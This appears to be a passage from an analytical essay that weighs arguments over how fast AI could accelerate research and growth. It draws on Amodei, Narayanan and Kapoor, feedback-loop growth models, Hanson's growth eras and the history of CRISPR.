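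Walker's argument is a good reason not to treat a list of automated steps as automated science. It has less bearing on how quickly AI could advance research. A patient benefits from a drug whether or not anyone can explain how a model found it, and Amodei expects powerful AI to invent new methods as well as follow old ones. One test of their disagreement would be whether scientists start to adopt experimental methods that an AI invented.

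### Whether reasoning limits research

Amodei gives the most careful defence of the second premise. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is the extra output from adding a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and what else limits it. He lists five such limits and suggests that AI could weaken some of them over time.

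| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Tests on cells that replace tests on animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists cannot choose between theories | Help to build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead | Better measuring tools, though not for chaos |
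| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

So Amodei thinks past delays have some relevance. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, then less and less as AI finds ways around them.

He also explains why he guesses that AI would speed up biology tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Suppose a line of research needs five experiments in a row, each taking a year and depending on the one before. A million AI biologists could pursue a huge number of such lines at once, but none would finish in less than five years. He thinks most major discoveries do not depend on one another in this way, so many could happen in parallel.

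Amodei's evidence that more intelligence would speed up biology is thinner. He argues that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill and not luck. The pattern could equally arise because early success brings money, good students and a well-equipped laboratory. He also argues that some discoveries came much later than they could have, and gives the example of CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, which scientists have adapted to edit genes. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it.

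The history of CRISPR supports him less than this suggests. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it was for. Biologists did not show by experiment that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described how to aim it at chosen DNA in 2012. Most of the 25 years passed before anyone knew there was a defence to repurpose. A cleverer reader might have guessed its function sooner (some biologists did in 2005, by comparing DNA sequences), but somebody still had to sequence the viruses and run the experiments.

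Amodei also thinks that hundreds of comparable discoveries are waiting for scientists who can connect what is already known. If he is right, even ten a year would not exhaust them for decades. But nobody can count discoveries that have not been made, and CRISPR shows how easily a discovery can seem, in hindsight, to have been possible earlier than it was. The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas as the most important part of their work, so the premise is probably half right, but slow experiments and trials make it hard to accept more of it for biology.

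### Whether AI can supply its own complements

AI can clearly supply some complements, such as the software a laboratory uses. Complements that belong to somebody else, such as a hospital's records or a regulator's rules, are harder for it to supply.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who warned that AI could slow science, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and the reorganisation that follows. In their account, each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not make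 the later stages equally fast.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the gap between starting to use AI and depending on it. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He also argued that slow adoption holds back invention, because models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. He gave self-driving cars as an example. In research, this would mean an AI chemist improves only as fast as laboratories send back results, while an AI mathematician can practise against a proof checker without waiting for experiments.

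Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that self-improvement would not remove these limits. An AI that redesigned itself would be more capable, but it would still need patients for a trial and permission to run one. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though everyone involved knows how much the delay in replacing it costs.

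They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it concerns what happens after AI improves. That is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. They call its core "almost tautological". It is nearly a truism that AI has to be in use before it can help anyone, but we can't infer from that alone whether the wait will be three years or thirty. They base their forecast of "decades" on earlier technologies, which is the evidence the other side rejects.

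Pure mathematics also fits their scheme badly. A theorem counts as a discovery as soon as somebody proves it, so few steps separate a better model from the result. This example doesn't refute their view, because a proof changes little outside mathematics until other people use it, but the view is stronger as a forecast about society than about science.

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, were calling AI "transformative" and expected it to keep improving quickly. They still think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect institutions as they are. They accept that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, for example, but ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs on computers.

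They link to Amodei's essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome obstacles. This is unfair to Amodei, who lists five obstacles and himself suggests reforming trials. Both sides agree that AI is powerful, trials are slow and people can improve them. They disagree about how long the improvement will take, and neither has a way to calculate it.

### How feedback could make growth accelerate

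In its most ambitious form, the third premise describes a feedback loop in which AI's output pays for more AI. Human population once grew through a similar loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas about farming produced more food, and more food supported more people. An essay from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, recounts how the economist Michael Kremer tested this idea in 1993 on population estimates going back a million years. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more inventors. If AI can do research, extra output can again lead to more researchers, this time in the form of computers.

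Growth accelerates only if enough comes back each time round the loop. Aghion and colleagues derive the condition for a formula that multiplies tasks together, with a fixed number of human researchers:

σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

Here α is the share of ordinary production that machines do, β is the share of research they do, and σ measures how strongly knowledge raises output. The parameter φ is positive if existing knowledge helps researchers find more and negative if it leaves them with harder problems.

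The left-hand side is the percentage that a 1 percent rise in knowledge adds to knowledge after one trip round the loop. The rise makes the economy richer, which eventually gives it σ/(1 − α) percent more machines. Each extra percent of machines eventually adds β/(1 − φ) percent to knowledge through research. If the loop adds more than 1 percent, every round is larger than the last, but if it adds less, the rounds shrink and the feedback gives only a limited boost.

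In the earlier example, research productivity halves whenever knowledge grows by 30 percent, which implies that 1 − φ is 2.7. With σ set to 1, the condition gives the following results.

| Ordinary production done by machines | Research done by machines | Knowledge returned for each 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.19 percent |
| One third | All of it | 0.56 percent |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 0.86 percent |
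| 75 percent | 75 percent | 1.11 percent |

On these numbers, fully automating research would not be enough to make growth accelerate, because the output that pays for computers would still depend on human workers. Machines would also have to do about 63 percent of ordinary production. But this result is very sensitive to φ, so how fast ideas get harder to find matters as much as how capable AI becomes. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, existing knowledge helps researchers, with φ at one half, and the loop returns 2 percent when machines do half of everything.

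Multiplying is also the generous assumption. If research has weak links, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only when machines do every task. Partial automation can still help a great deal. Suppose AI takes over about 5 percent of the remaining research tasks every year. After 13 years, people have half as many tasks left, so twice as many researchers can work on each one. In the strictest weak-link model, with plenty of computing power, this has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States needs such a doubling every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

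In that model, going from 98 to 99 percent automation helps research as much as going from 0 to 50 percent, since both halve the work left to people. Growth is faster than it would be without AI, but it stays steady unless AI takes over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

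Some of these models predict infinite output in finite time, which is impossible. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* lists this among the objections to explosive growth. The feedback argument could still hold, because growth could be extraordinary for several decades before limits on energy, land or materials stopped it. But the objection does mean that the models are least reliable for the period people most want to know about. Anthropic estimates that current AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of researchers' hours, well below the shares in the table that would start an acceleration.

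### Growth has jumped before

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, uses no theory of AI. It finds that three eras of steady growth describe estimates of world output over two million years well.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
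| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another change of the same size followed, world output would double every one to three weeks. In a scenario Hanson described, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The date of 2020 for industry looks odd because Hanson's model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and the model implied that this would shorten towards 6.3 years. Instead, world output has since grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a doubling time of more than 20 years.

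The forecast also depends on a choice between two curves that fit the past almost equally well. Hanson preferred the one with three eras, which differs from the data by an average of 1.7 percent. A simpler one with four eras differs by 1.8 percent and puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. When he fitted both curves only to data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000, the simpler one came much closer to the true 37-fold increase, predicting 35-fold growth while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold.

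Two jumps between eras are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson gets a third only by counting the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The data are also poor, because for everything before 10,000 BCE he had only two population estimates, which he used as a proxy for output. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a more elaborate model admitted that the data were too bad for "fancy math" to be clearly better than verbal debate. In the abstract of another version of his paper, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new era.

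A population forecast from 1960 shows the risk of extrapolating an accelerating curve. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The curve had described the previous two thousand years well, but it did not allow for people choosing to have smaller families.

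Hanson's case still supports a modest but important point, that a long record of slow growth doesn't rule out faster growth. An observer in 1700 could have cited thousands of years of slow growth as proof that fast growth was impossible, and would have been wrong. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that the 120 years of steady growth since 1900 are too short a period to rule out another change. Hanson suggests looking for signs of one in things that already grow faster than the economy. Around 1750, the number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years, while the whole economy took about a century to double. Computing has grown at least as conspicuously in recent decades. But he warns that most things that grow this way slow down before they can speed up the rest of the economy.

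### What an analogy can show

Pichai compared AI with fire and electricity, and others compare it with writing. People choose these examples because they succeeded. They rarely compare AI with airships or nuclear power, although people once expected a great deal of both. In 1954, an American official promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter.

Suppose, for example, that experts have hailed 100 inventions as the next electricity, and that 10 of them transformed society. Of those 10, 9 improved quickly and attracted heavy investment in their first years, but so did 30 of the 90 that disappointed. An invention with this promising start then has a 9 in 39 chance of transforming society, or 23 percent. That is higher than the 10 percent rate for all 100 inventions, but far below the near-certainty that someone would infer from the successes alone.

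The same selection affects arguments for patience. Electricity took four decades to raise productivity but then raised it greatly, which makes a slow start look like a normal stage on the way to success. The comparison leaves out inventions that started slowly and never succeeded. Sceptics can also be selective, by citing electricity and leaving out sulfa drugs.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) looks at seven upheavals, from writing and the Black Death to nuclear weapons and the internet, and observes that societies absorbed them all. He takes this as a sign that AI's typical effects will be manageable, but allows that some could be extreme. But the record would look the same just before the first upheaval that societies failed to absorb, so it can show that such failures are rare but cannot rule out that AI will cause one.

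He does propose some signs that would distinguish a break from a continuation, including AI systems substantially improving their own training without human oversight, and shortages of data, energy or computing power ceasing to matter. These are sensible things to watch, but he sets no thresholds, so two people could look at the AI companies of 2026 and disagree about whether the first sign had already appeared.

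A past delay is better evidence about AI when its cause is still present. Mill owners were slow to adopt electricity because they had to replace their buildings, which most scientists do not have to do to use a language model. Babylonian astronomers studying Saturn had to wait for the planet to move, and researchers testing whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later have to wait for much the same reason, because what they are studying takes years to happen. Comparing causes does not require deciding whether AI as a whole resembles an earlier technology such as fire. It also avoids most of the selection problem, because the same cause can affect technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded.

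### When the acceleration would begin

Even if AI is different in kind, Amodei's five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. He later repeated his definition of that term word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If powerful AI arrives in 2048 and he is right about what follows, his century of progress in biology would be complete between 2053 and 2058. Someone who expects powerful AI to take decades can therefore still accept his argument about what it would do.

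The date also depends on how strict the threshold is. If AI had to outperform professionals in every office job, it would not meet the threshold until it did so in the last one, which might have nothing to do with research. Amodei requires AI to be superior only in most relevant fields, so it could meet his threshold years earlier.

The Riemann proof came decades sooner than Tao had speculated, which is a reason to distrust late forecasts but doesn't support any particular early date. The proof was also in mathematics, where AI can check its own work, which it often cannot do in biology and other fields that Amodei's definition covers.
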